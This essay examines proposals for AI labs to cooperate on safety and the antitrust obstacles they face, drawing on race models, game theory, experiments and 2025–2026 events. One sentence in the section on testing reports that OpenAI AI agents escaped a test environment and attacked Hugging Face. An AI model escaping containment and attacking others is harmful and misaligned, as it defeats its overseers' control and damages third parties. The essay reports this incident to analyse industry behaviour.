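# Proposals for safety cooperation among AI labs and their antitrust obstacles

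## The labs, the proposals and the legal question

AI labs are companies that develop advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Safety cooperation means that these competitors keep to common precautions, such as testing a system properly before selling it. From 2013 onward, researchers proposed ways for labs to cooperate on safety, many of which needed no new government action. These proposals face obstacles under competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, which prohibits agreements and conduct that suppress competition. The law limits what competitors may agree about how they behave in the market, and a good motive does not by itself make such an agreement lawful.

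Suppose two rival labs each have a new model almost ready for sale. At both, the staff who test for dangerous behaviour ask for three more months, and the chief executives would like to say yes. But a lab that waits alone will lose customers to the one that launches first, so both launch on the original date with their tests unfinished. If the two executives agreed by phone that neither would release before the end of the quarter, both labs could finish their tests and neither would lose customers to the other. Customers may object that two of the main suppliers have privately decided when a better product will reach the market, leaving everybody to pay for the older one for three months. The agreement might be illegal, and a cautious company lawyer would probably advise against the call.

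The case is invented, but it closely resembles a hypothetical one in OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019). There, a company rushes out an image recognition model before its engineers have adequately evaluated it in real conditions, because it fears that competitors will reach the niche first. A 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, suggested that a coordinated pause across the whole industry might be the most valuable safety measure available to it, and also the form of collaboration most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

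### Races, shared problems and the purpose of competition law

In a race to the bottom on safety, each developer cuts safety work to keep up with rivals, leaving all of them with riskier systems. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe how it starts. One company shifts resources from safety to speed, which improves its expected position in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others then have a reason to make the same cut to catch up. If they all do, they finish in roughly the order they would have anyway, but with more dangerous products.

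This makes the race a collective action problem, a situation in which all would gain if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. An older definition, which the social theorist Jon Elster drew from the economist Thomas Schelling, covers only cases where each party does better by holding out regardless of what the others do. Askell and colleagues loosen it so that each party need only do better given what it thinks the others will do. Under Elster's definition, a lab in the three-month case would launch early even if it knew its rival would wait. Under the looser one, it may launch early only because it fears that its rival won't wait, in which case a believable promise from the rival could change its mind. Several proposals in this literature are attempts to make such a promise.

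"Cooperate" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. For Askell and colleagues, a company cooperates when it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defects when it doesn't. Responsible development, by their account, includes being willing to delay a release until the developer has established that the system is safe for its users and the public. Companies that all do this can still compete over research, customers and price. A lab could even cooperate in this sense without speaking to another lab, and the legal trouble begins only when labs talk to one another to make sure that everybody holds back.

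Sellers often face collective action problems, and the public often benefits when they fail to solve them. A large part of competition law exists to stop sellers from solving such problems, which is why it might object to cooperation among labs. In a price war, for example, every seller would earn more if all of them kept prices up, but each cuts prices anyway and buyers pay less. Askell and colleagues use the same example, and they describe antitrust law as intended to preserve the competition that helps consumers and prevent the collusion that hurts them.

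According to *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021), competition gives the public lower prices, better products, more innovation, greater efficiency and less concentration of power than a monopoly would. These benefits come partly from uncertainty. A company that doesn't know what its rival will charge or launch next month has to prepare for a strong move, and customers benefit from that preparation. An agreement on release dates removes some of that uncertainty, whatever the reason for the agreement.

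Pollution has the same structure as a price war, but it harms the public, whereas a price war benefits it. Each factory saves money by polluting, though all of them might accept cleaner production if the others did too, and people who never bought their products breathe the smoke. Economists call a harm that falls on outsiders, and that the producer doesn't pay for, a negative externality. Askell and colleagues treat a safety race as the same kind of problem if it leaves AI systems less safe than is best for society and less safe than the companies themselves would like.

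If an undertested model mainly fails the people who pay for it, and they can tell, they can switch to a more careful lab, so competition encourages safety. But if the model helps someone attack a power grid, the victims were never customers, and competition between labs gives them little protection. People who think of AI failures as product defects will therefore tend to see a safety agreement between labs as a pretext for a cartel, while those who think of them as pollution will tend to see the same agreement as long overdue. Both views can be right, because the same model can fail in both ways.

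The two executives' deal would be a horizontal agreement, meaning one between competitors. A contract between a lab and its chip supplier is vertical, because the two companies operate at different levels of the supply chain. Competition authorities generally consider horizontal agreements more dangerous, and Hua and Belfield explain why. A lab suffers when its chip supplier raises prices, so it will want to prevent the increase. But when a lab raises its own prices, its competitors may gain, so competitors have a reason to encourage each other to raise prices.

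Hua and Belfield explain that under EU law, an informal understanding between companies can count as an agreement, even without a signed contract. The rules on agreements don't cover a lab that decides entirely by itself to wait three months, so it matters a great deal how labs come to act alike. Hua and Belfield also point out that legal uncertainty alone could deter companies from cooperating, even in ways a court would have allowed.

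### The literature before 2023

In October 2013 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, published *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). They built a mathematical model of teams that can finish an AI sooner by skimping on safety. Near the end they suggested that teams might make agreements to avoid a race to the bottom when the situation was especially dangerous. They did not discuss whether such agreements would be lawful. The journal *AI and Society* published a later version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016).

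The idea reached the labs' leaders soon afterwards. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought academics and industry figures together at Asilomar in California to look for common ground on AI. The institute's programme listed Sam Altman of OpenAI and Kent Walker of Google on the same panel about AI and law. Participants revised a long list of draft principles and then voted on them. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), 23 principles survived, each with the support of at least 90% of those present. Under the fifth of the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), "Race Avoidance", teams developing AI should cooperate actively so that they don't cut corners on safety standards.

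The principle is a single sentence, with nothing about who would check compliance or what would happen to a team that ignored it, so it was easy for nearly everyone to support. Conn (2017) gathered reactions to it that August in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, and several were doubtful. Susan Craw, a professor of AI, strongly favoured the principle but expected it to be hard to police. Conn also quoted a recent remark by Elon Musk about the position of AI companies: "If your competitor is racing toward AI and you don't, they will crush you."

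OpenAI then promised, in its Charter of 9 April 2018, to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI). Researchers came to call this promise the Assist Clause. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that it feared the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions.

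In July 2019, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation, published a paper on what would make it worthwhile for companies to cooperate on safety. OpenAI published a shorter summary for general readers the same month, by Askell, Brundage and Jack Clark. The image recognition example given earlier comes from that summary.

Hua and Belfield cite an unpublished manuscript of March 2019 in which Haydn Belfield set out antitrust objections to the Windfall Clause, a proposed advance commitment by an AI company to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The full proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), came out in January 2020 as a report of the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute. In April 2020 Brundage, Belfield, Shahar Avin, Jasmine Wang, Gretchen Krueger and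 others published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, on mechanisms for supporting verifiable claims about AI.

In *Antitrust-Compliant AI Industry Self-Regulation*, posted online on 7 July 2020, Cullen O'Keefe, lead author on the Windfall Clause report, examines whether US antitrust law would allow AI engineers to agree, through a professional code of ethics, not to build unsafe AI. LawAI reissued the paper in its working paper series in September 2021. In that version, O'Keefe (2021) says he is not arguing that such an agreement would be legal, only that there is a respectable case for judging it by the more lenient of two tests.

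Hua and Belfield's study of EU law, which runs to more than a hundred pages, appeared in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* in spring 2021. For each of fourteen forms of cooperation, they examine what competition concerns it might raise and how companies could reduce them. They leave aside whether competition law helps or hinders the governance of AI overall. They assume that their readers want to uphold the law and make the cooperation succeed, and advise them on how to do both. Belfield presented the work at a conference in San Francisco in 2022, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Cambridge University centre where he and Hua both held posts.

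Several of these people, including Askell, Brundage, Hadfield and O'Keefe, worked for the companies they were writing about. The Windfall Clause report by O'Keefe and colleagues came from Oxford, but its title page gives an OpenAI address for him. A separate report by O'Keefe, *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?*, lists him as a policy research scientist at OpenAI and an affiliate of two outside research groups. Shin-Shin Hua was an antitrust attorney at the British telecommunications group BT. She and Belfield state that their combined experience includes nine years of representing clients such as Google and Nvidia in competition and technology cases.

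It seems fair to give these works somewhat less weight for this reason. A company has obvious reasons to prefer rules it writes with its competitors to rules somebody else writes, and its staff may come to share that preference without noticing. But people inside a lab are well placed to feel the pressure to hurry, and O'Keefe's paper, at least, makes only modest claims about the lawfulness of self-regulation. Perhaps the bigger reason for caution is that so few people are involved. Brundage, Belfield and O'Keefe each contributed to more than one of the works above, so agreement among these works is weaker evidence than the number of titles suggests.

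The question became practical in 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the whole industry to cooperate on slowing down for the sake of safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Within a week, four paying subscribers had sued the four men's companies under the antitrust laws, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

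## How competition can lower safety: the race models

The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues remains the best-known account of how a race can lower safety, and researchers were still citing it in 2026. In the model, the first AI will be very powerful and transformative, so each team has a strong reason to finish first.

### A race decided by capability minus safety

Each team in the model has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first, so adding safety lowers a team's score by the same amount. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team.

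The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. If a rival builds a successful AI, each of the other teams gets 1 − e. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. For a company, e can represent the commercial loss from coming second rather than hatred of the rival. A lab that would still get half the value of the prize after losing has an e of 0.5.

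Suppose there are only two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. A team's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds if it wins, s for the leader and t for the trailing team. The trailing team values its own success at 1 and the leader's at 1 − e, so winning is worth t to it and losing is worth s(1 − e). It therefore prefers to win if t is above s(1 − e). To overcome the leader's advantage, it must be less careful, with t below s − Δ. No value of t meets both conditions when s is at most Δ/e. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as Δ/e, or choose full safety if Δ/e is more than 1, without giving the trailing team a reason to overtake it. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

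With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, a leader that tries to keep its safety at 0.8 will be undercut, because the trailing team can win by dropping just below 0.6 and is willing to go down to 0.4. The leader therefore has to cut its own precautions. This stops when the leader reaches 0.4, because the trailing team would then have to go below 0.2 to win, and letting the leader win is already worth 0.2 to it. The leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 1, the trailing team would give up all its precautions before it accepted defeat, so the leader has to drop to 0.2 to win, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

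The stronger team wins in both cases, as it would have if both teams had been fully careful. The trailing team's willingness to cut corners doesn't change who wins, but it makes the result much more dangerous for both.

### What the teams know, and how many there are

To calculate the average danger, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability matters much more than any advantage a team could gain by skimping on safety. They compare three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

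| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team in that position assumes it has an average chance of winning, and a small cut in safety would raise that chance only slightly while making its own victory more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to risk cutting safety. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, since a leader that can see a rival just behind it has to cut its precautions. The paper calls this an information hazard, meaning that people would be better off not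 knowing something true.

They found that secrecy is not always safer. In the third row, where skill and enmity are both fairly low, making all capabilities public is safer than leaving each team to know only its own. They also noted that secrecy can hinder the trust teams need to reach agreements. The model covers only information about capability. It does not cover what happens when a lab can check a rival's precautions, which a safety agreement would require.

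*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, complicates the result further. It models two firms that choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, and finds that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a careful pace. This may well be compatible with the 2013 finding. In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once, so it can't make its caution depend on its rival's. Firms that adjust their speed as they go can do this, but only if they know roughly how far along their rival is.

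More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, shown in the last two rows, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and others in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed.

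Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge and reducing enmity between them by building trust, sharing technology or forming joint projects. Most of these steps would require horizontal agreements between labs.

### Whether it pays to be first

With a lead of 0.2, the leader can be fully safe if enmity is 0.2 or less. The danger of a real race therefore depends heavily on how much a lab loses by coming second, and researchers disagree about how large that loss is.

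Askell and colleagues list several advantages of being first. A company can patent its innovations or keep them secret, make it inconvenient for customers to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before its rivals do. But a company that enters later can copy the leader's research, learn from its experience in the market and wait for regulators to decide. Some of the business research they cite finds that latecomers often do better overall. They accept that AI may not have a first-mover advantage, and describe their paper as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios. People who quote their argument as a description of the industry tend to omit that it is conditional.

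*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025) takes nearly the opposite view. It treats the race to AGI as strictly winner-takes-all, with the first to arrive gaining decisive military, geopolitical and economic dominance. The second also suffers if the first one's AI causes a global catastrophe, so waiting doesn't protect it from the leader's mistakes. The argument is mainly about states, and it assumes the winner-takes-all payoff. An article in Lawfare disputes that assumption, pointing out that AI has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon and that weapons developed in one country have historically spread quickly to others able to build them.

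The competitors' beliefs may matter more than who is right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) leaves open whether a winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage, but warns that worry that one could may drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners.

Askell and colleagues think AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead but never reach an end point. A company in such a race would still have a reason to hurry, especially if its rivals were close behind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which firms can go on racing forever if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. Askell and colleagues also cite research showing that perpetual races tend to leave one company entrenched in the lead, and a company that far ahead has less reason to trade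 safety for speed. This is a problem for anyone who wants both safety and competition, because in these models the pressure to hurry is often lowest when one company dominates.

### Why drug companies don't race to the bottom

Askell and colleagues raise the objection that pharmaceutical companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet do not generally compete by skipping safety work. They think the most plausible explanation is that older industries have been made to bear more of the cost of their safety failures. Regulation, industry self-regulation, liability and customers' choices raise the "bottom" to a level that most people find acceptable. Companies still race, but they can't gain much by going below that level.

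They argue that these pressures are weaker for AI. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model any better than airline passengers can judge aviation software, and developers and regulators may not be able to measure it well either. A very large accident could cost more than the company can pay, so the threat of a lawsuit would make it account for only part of the damage. Without a higher minimum level of safety, they think, companies could cut safety so far that winning was barely worth it. A company might even release a system it considered worse than no system at all, because it expected a rival's to be worse still.

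This answer seems right but incomplete, and it weakens the case for agreements between labs. If regulation and liability explain much of why medicines are tolerably safe, they are an obvious remedy for AI too. Askell and colleagues add in a footnote that drug companies may behave differently for other reasons, including that building a large lead may not be the best strategy in a technology race. If that is true of drugs, it could also be true of AI.

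### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a model in which the length of the race decides much of the outcome. Teams earn a little in each round, and the first to finish the race takes a much larger prize. An unsafe team moves faster than a safe one by a factor v, but runs a risk, p, of a setback that wipes out its gains. (The paper calls the speed factor s, the letter used above for safety.) Teams copy strategies that do well, so those strategies spread.

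In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything earned on the way. Two teams share the prize if both act safely or both act unsafely. If both act unsafely, the prize is worth v times as much per round because they finish sooner, but each team loses its share with probability p. Acting safely is therefore better for the group when v(1 − p) is less than 1, or p > 1 − 1/v.

Teams act safely voluntarily only when the risk is much higher. A safe team gets half the prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe team and half against another unsafe one. Added across both cases, the unsafe team gets three times as much, before accounting for its extra speed (v) and the risk (p). Safe behaviour is therefore more likely to spread than unsafe behaviour only when p > 1 − 1/(3v).

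If cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast, these two thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, the danger is enough to make teams careful without any rule. Between the two, in what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, all the teams would be better off being safe but end up unsafe. Below 0.33, moving fast is better for the group too, so a safety rule would make the teams worse off. With more teams in a short race, the dilemma zone grows and the zone of voluntary safety disappears, because it becomes more likely that at least one team is unsafe, and that team wins.

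They also tested a strategy that starts out safe and then copies whatever the other team did last. This made no difference to the thresholds in a short race, although such mutual threats can sustain cooperation in many repeated games, because one careful round against an unsafe rival is enough to lose the prize. In a long race, the per-round earnings matter more and safe strategies generally do better. The remaining dilemma is the reverse of the one in a short race, as teams are sometimes more cautious than is best for them as a group.

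These results usefully correct the idea that every AI race needs restraint. But the low-risk zone should be read with care, because Han and colleagues measure welfare as the average payoff of the teams. Although they extend the model to setbacks that hit other racers, the average still excludes losses to bystanders, which are the main reason to worry about AI races. Among the other limits they list, exposed misconduct doesn't delay the finish in their model, and the model treats AGI as the prize in one race, when it would probably require solutions to many separate problems.

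Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tried a similar game on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Paired participants repeatedly chose between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices increased the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Each game lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20% chance of being the last.

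The preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the most reliable predictor was the opponent's last move, with people more likely to choose Unsafe after the other player did. The finding in the paper's title is less certain. Players who were ahead after two safe moves were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). Players in an experiment also differ greatly from a company with lawyers, a board and a safety team. Still, the result about opponents fits the formal models, and it suggests that the first unsafe move in a race may harm everybody.

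### How talk of a race can start one

Describing AI as a race could help to make it one if people respond to what they think their rivals are doing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) made this concern prominent in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which considers the dangers of the race narrative alongside those of an actual race. These dangers include corner-cutting on safety and governance, and a greater risk of conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

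The 2013 model shows how this could work. Suppose a leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5, so that it can maintain a safety level of 0.4. If speeches and newspaper advertisements then convince both teams that second place is worth nothing, enmity rises to 1 and safety falls to 0.2, even though neither team's technology has changed. Rumours that a rival is catching up would have a similar effect, because the teams would believe the lead was smaller. Askell and colleagues share the worry and warn against needlessly adversarial language. Their own analysis mostly treats companies as if they cared only about profit, but they don't believe this and caution that treating companies that way can be self-fulfilling.

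Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI's submission on the US government's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times. Yet China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The article quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh calling the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. He co-wrote the research behind the article, so it extends his earlier argument but doesn't independently confirm it.

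The article makes a good case that talk of a race has helped companies that oppose regulation. It has less about whether such talk has made any lab less careful. It also concerns rivalry between countries, but the American labs would compete for customers and researchers even if nobody in Washington mentioned China.

### Testing and safety commitments in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with the newer o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Sources attributed the change to OpenAI's wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, which is close to what the models predict. They also described the tests as less thorough and short of resources, which suggests that automation had not made up for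 the lost time. The report relies on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

The same month, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework saying that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions make the clause much milder than the undercutting in the 2013 model, but it still makes one lab's precautions depend openly on another's.

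OpenAI has also held back while its rivals were active. In 2026, after a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models, as Fortune (2026) reported. So competition doesn't rule out every pause, at least after a public and embarrassing accident. But within weeks of the attack, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk.

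The most direct evidence is Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks. According to Semafor, Anthropic would have stopped training a model that reached a certain threshold under the old policy unless it could be certain the model was safe. The new policy dropped that promise. In the policy document, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

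A company that gives up a burdensome promise has an interest in blaming its competitors, and Anthropic gave other reasons too. It said the political climate had shifted toward competitiveness and growth, and Kaplan thought the technology had outpaced the old policy, as Firstpost reported. The evidence from both labs shows that people inside them regard competition as a reason to do less, or promise less, on safety. It can't show how much of the change competition caused, because nobody can observe how Anthropic would have behaved without rivals. Nobody can observe whether the change made its models more dangerous, either. Kaplan's explanation does imply that Anthropic might have kept its promise if it had expected its competitors to make one too.

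## When cooperating pays for a lab

Askell and colleagues use a simple game to examine how confident a lab would need to be in its rivals before it made sense to keep a costly safety promise. As before, a lab "cooperates" if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety and "defects" if it doesn't.

### The game

Two labs each make one choice. The table gives the value of each outcome to the first lab.

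| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab cooperates** | a | b |
| **Lab defects** | c | d |

These values take in everything the lab cares about, including its attitude to risk. The lab's trust in its rival, p, is the probability it gives to the rival cooperating. Cooperating therefore has an expected value of pa + (1 − p)b and defecting has one of pc + (1 − p)d. Askell and colleagues treat it as rational to cooperate when

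pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Suppose being careful together is worth 4 to each lab (a), and rushing together is worth 1 (d). A lab that is careful alone gets 0 (b), and one that rushes while its rival is careful gets 5 (c). If p is the probability that the rival is careful, cooperating is worth 4p on average and defecting is worth 4p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so a lab that was certain of its rival's good faith would still rush. Both labs would prefer 4 to 1, but even a fully believable promise to be careful would not give the other lab a reason to cooperate. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

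If rushing alone is worth only 3, perhaps because customers have begun to ask for test results, a lab does better by cooperating when 4p is greater than 2p + 1, or when p is above 1/2. If the value of being careful alone also rises to 0.5, the threshold falls to 1/3. This game is called a stag hunt, and in it each lab wants to be careful if the other is and only fears being left behind. Kaplan's remark about competitors "blazing ahead" fits the stag hunt better than the prisoner's dilemma, because it is a complaint about low trust and a low b, and doesn't suggest that Anthropic would have liked to rush while everyone else was careful.

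Askell and colleagues draw five factors from the inequality, and OpenAI's summary of the paper illustrates them.

| Factor | Change in the game | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Companies disclose how much they spend on safety |
| Shared upside | a rises | Fraud and risk staff from different companies meet to compare methods |
| Low exposure | b rises | Electronics makers had to give up lead solder to sell in the EU, so one that kept using it did little harm to the rest |
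| Low advantage | c falls | A maker of non-standard USB connectors gains little, because they don't fit most devices |
| Shared downside | d falls | One company's accident damages public trust in the whole industry |

(A footnote in the paper has b and c moving in the opposite directions, apparently by mistake. The inequality and the paper's main text agree with the table.)

The factors affect one another. When two labs are nearly tied, each has more to gain from suddenly speeding up, so c is high. Each also knows this about the other, so p is low. Something similar happens when labs disagree about the danger. The less worried lab sees little harm in rushing. The more worried lab expects this and so has less reason to hold back, even though it would most like both labs to hold back.

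Greater danger doesn't always make trust more useful. If rushing together were a catastrophe, worth −1 in the first set of numbers, a lab that expects its rival to rush should be careful, because 0 is better than −1, but a lab that expects its rival to be careful should rush, because 5 is better than 4. Cooperating is the better choice only if p is below 1/2. Askell and colleagues acknowledge in their footnotes that trust can reduce the incentive to cooperate in such games, which they call anti-coordination games. So fear of the consequences of a race may not be enough to make labs cooperate if each expects the other to give way.

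The labs' payoffs can also differ. If joint caution creates more total value but leaves one lab worse off, the paper suggests the two labs could bargain to share the gains. A payment from one competitor to another for going slower would probably raise its own legal problems.

### Four ways to change the payoffs

Askell and colleagues recommend four strategies that labs and others could pursue, and say which factors each would move.

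The paper's first strategy is to correct mistaken beliefs about AI development. Some mistakes make cooperation look worse than it is, such as the belief that safety risks can be ignored, or that the labs' interests are more opposed than they are. Another is to care too much about relative gains. A lab that cares only about its lead is indifferent between both labs getting 4 and both getting 1, so it sees no reason to cooperate. Correcting these errors would change the payoffs as the labs perceive them, and labs would trust each other more if each knew that the others shared its concerns. The paper cites the Asilomar principles as a public statement that helps with this. But correcting mistakes won't give a lab a reason to cooperate if it correctly believes that c is greater than a.

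Joint research could change the real payoffs. If labs develop a safety method together, a careful lab loses less time by using it, so it is less exposed to a rival that rushes, and the rival gains less by rushing. Public joint projects also show who is working on what, which helps labs trust each other. Askell and colleagues suggest work on formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified), shared benchmarks and datasets for safety research. They add that the research must comply with antitrust law, and that results and code can be hard to separate from a company's product plans. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) draws on their account of the race and also recommends that labs coordinate on safety research.

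The third strategy is openness to oversight. Labs could explain their release decisions, let outsiders visit, or pay people to find faults in their systems. This should raise trust, and it lowers exposure and advantage because a lab that cuts corners is more likely to be noticed. Askell and colleagues don't want complete openness, since some systems are easy to misuse and some data is private. They prefer labs to open up in stages, each going a little further after the other has done so, which leaves less to gain from cheating at any stage. They also note that a lack of openness has blocked agreement on autonomous weapons, where some actors have cited the difficulty of monitoring as a reason not to accept strict rules.

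Finally, somebody could reward careful labs and penalise careless ones. The possible incentives include praise and criticism, money, legal penalties, and early access to the newest computing hardware. According to the paper, effective incentives should help with all five factors. This claim is less impressive because the category is so broad. It includes fines and prohibitions, which would need a government, and if those worked well the labs would have less need to cooperate.

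### Playing more than once

Labs compete for years, so a model in which each makes a single choice describes them poorly. Askell and colleagues think such a model makes the problem look harder than it is, because in a repeated game each lab can reward the other's caution and retaliate against its recklessness.

Repeated play can keep both labs careful even with the first set of numbers, for which no amount of trust was enough. Suppose the labs may play again after every round, and each is careful until the other rushes, after which it always rushes. A lab that rushes first gains 1 in that round (5 instead of 4) but loses 3 in every later round (1 instead of 4). If there is at least a 25% chance of another round each time, the threat of those later losses is enough to keep both labs careful.

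Trust can then build on itself, since a lab that sees a rival take a risk by trusting it has reason to trust the rival in return. Trust can also collapse in the same way. Askell and colleagues therefore see some value in forgiveness, which can stop a misunderstanding from becoming a permanent breakdown.

All this depends on a later round that matters. In another footnote, Askell and colleagues concede that if AI progress is very rapid, development may be more like a one-shot game, even without a sudden leap. The same problem arose in the short races that Han and colleagues modelled, where one careful round against an unsafe rival could lose the prize. If labs think the next model or two will settle the race, the chance of a meaningful further round could fall below 25%, and the threat of retaliation would stop working when it was most needed.

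The number of rounds labs consider also affects whether they see a collective action problem. In one round of the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, two unsafe players earned 2 each, while two safe players earned 1 each. Over the whole game, two players who were always safe could expect 59 each. Two who were always unsafe could expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding a setback, which gives 61.2 if the maximum risk is 10% and 27.2 if it is 60%. Two safe players can expect more than two unsafe players once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%. Two labs whose risk estimates fell on either side of that threshold would disagree about whether they had a collective action problem, and an executive who looked only at this quarter's results would not see one at either level of risk.

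Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse repeated play in much more detail in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a full stop to a maximum speed, and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can "race" at full speed or "pace" themselves to match safety research.

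In the simplest version, the disaster risk is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. Suppose that racing together would add 10 percentage points a year to each firm's profit growth compared with pacing together, while slowing down alone against a racing rival would reduce a firm's growth by 20 points. If the disaster rate is below 10% a year, stable pacing is impossible, because either firm would do better by racing. If it is above 20%, only pacing is stable. Between 10% and 20%, both outcomes are stable. Both firms would then prefer to pace, but neither can ensure this by slowing down, since the other may keep racing. They can sustain pacing if each would respond to any departure by racing from then on.

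The middle range resembles the stag hunt, and a conversation between executives could do the most good there. The low range is more worrying. A yearly disaster risk of 9% would horrify the public, but these firms would still race because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the losses to society. Faster safety research would also help, because a firm that slows down to match it would give up less growth.

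### Knowing whether a rival has kept its word

The game assumes that each lab fully understands what the other is doing, that a lab either cooperates or defects, and that defection is deliberate. Askell and colleagues admit that these assumptions are unrealistic and say that a fuller analysis would need a more realistic account of defection. A lab can spend a little less on safety without abandoning it, and it may defect unintentionally because it failed to foresee the effects of its low spending. If the terms of an agreement are also vague, there may be no clear line between keeping it and breaking it, and so no obvious moment for a rival to respond.

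At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was very hard to reach an enforceable agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why such coordination is hard.

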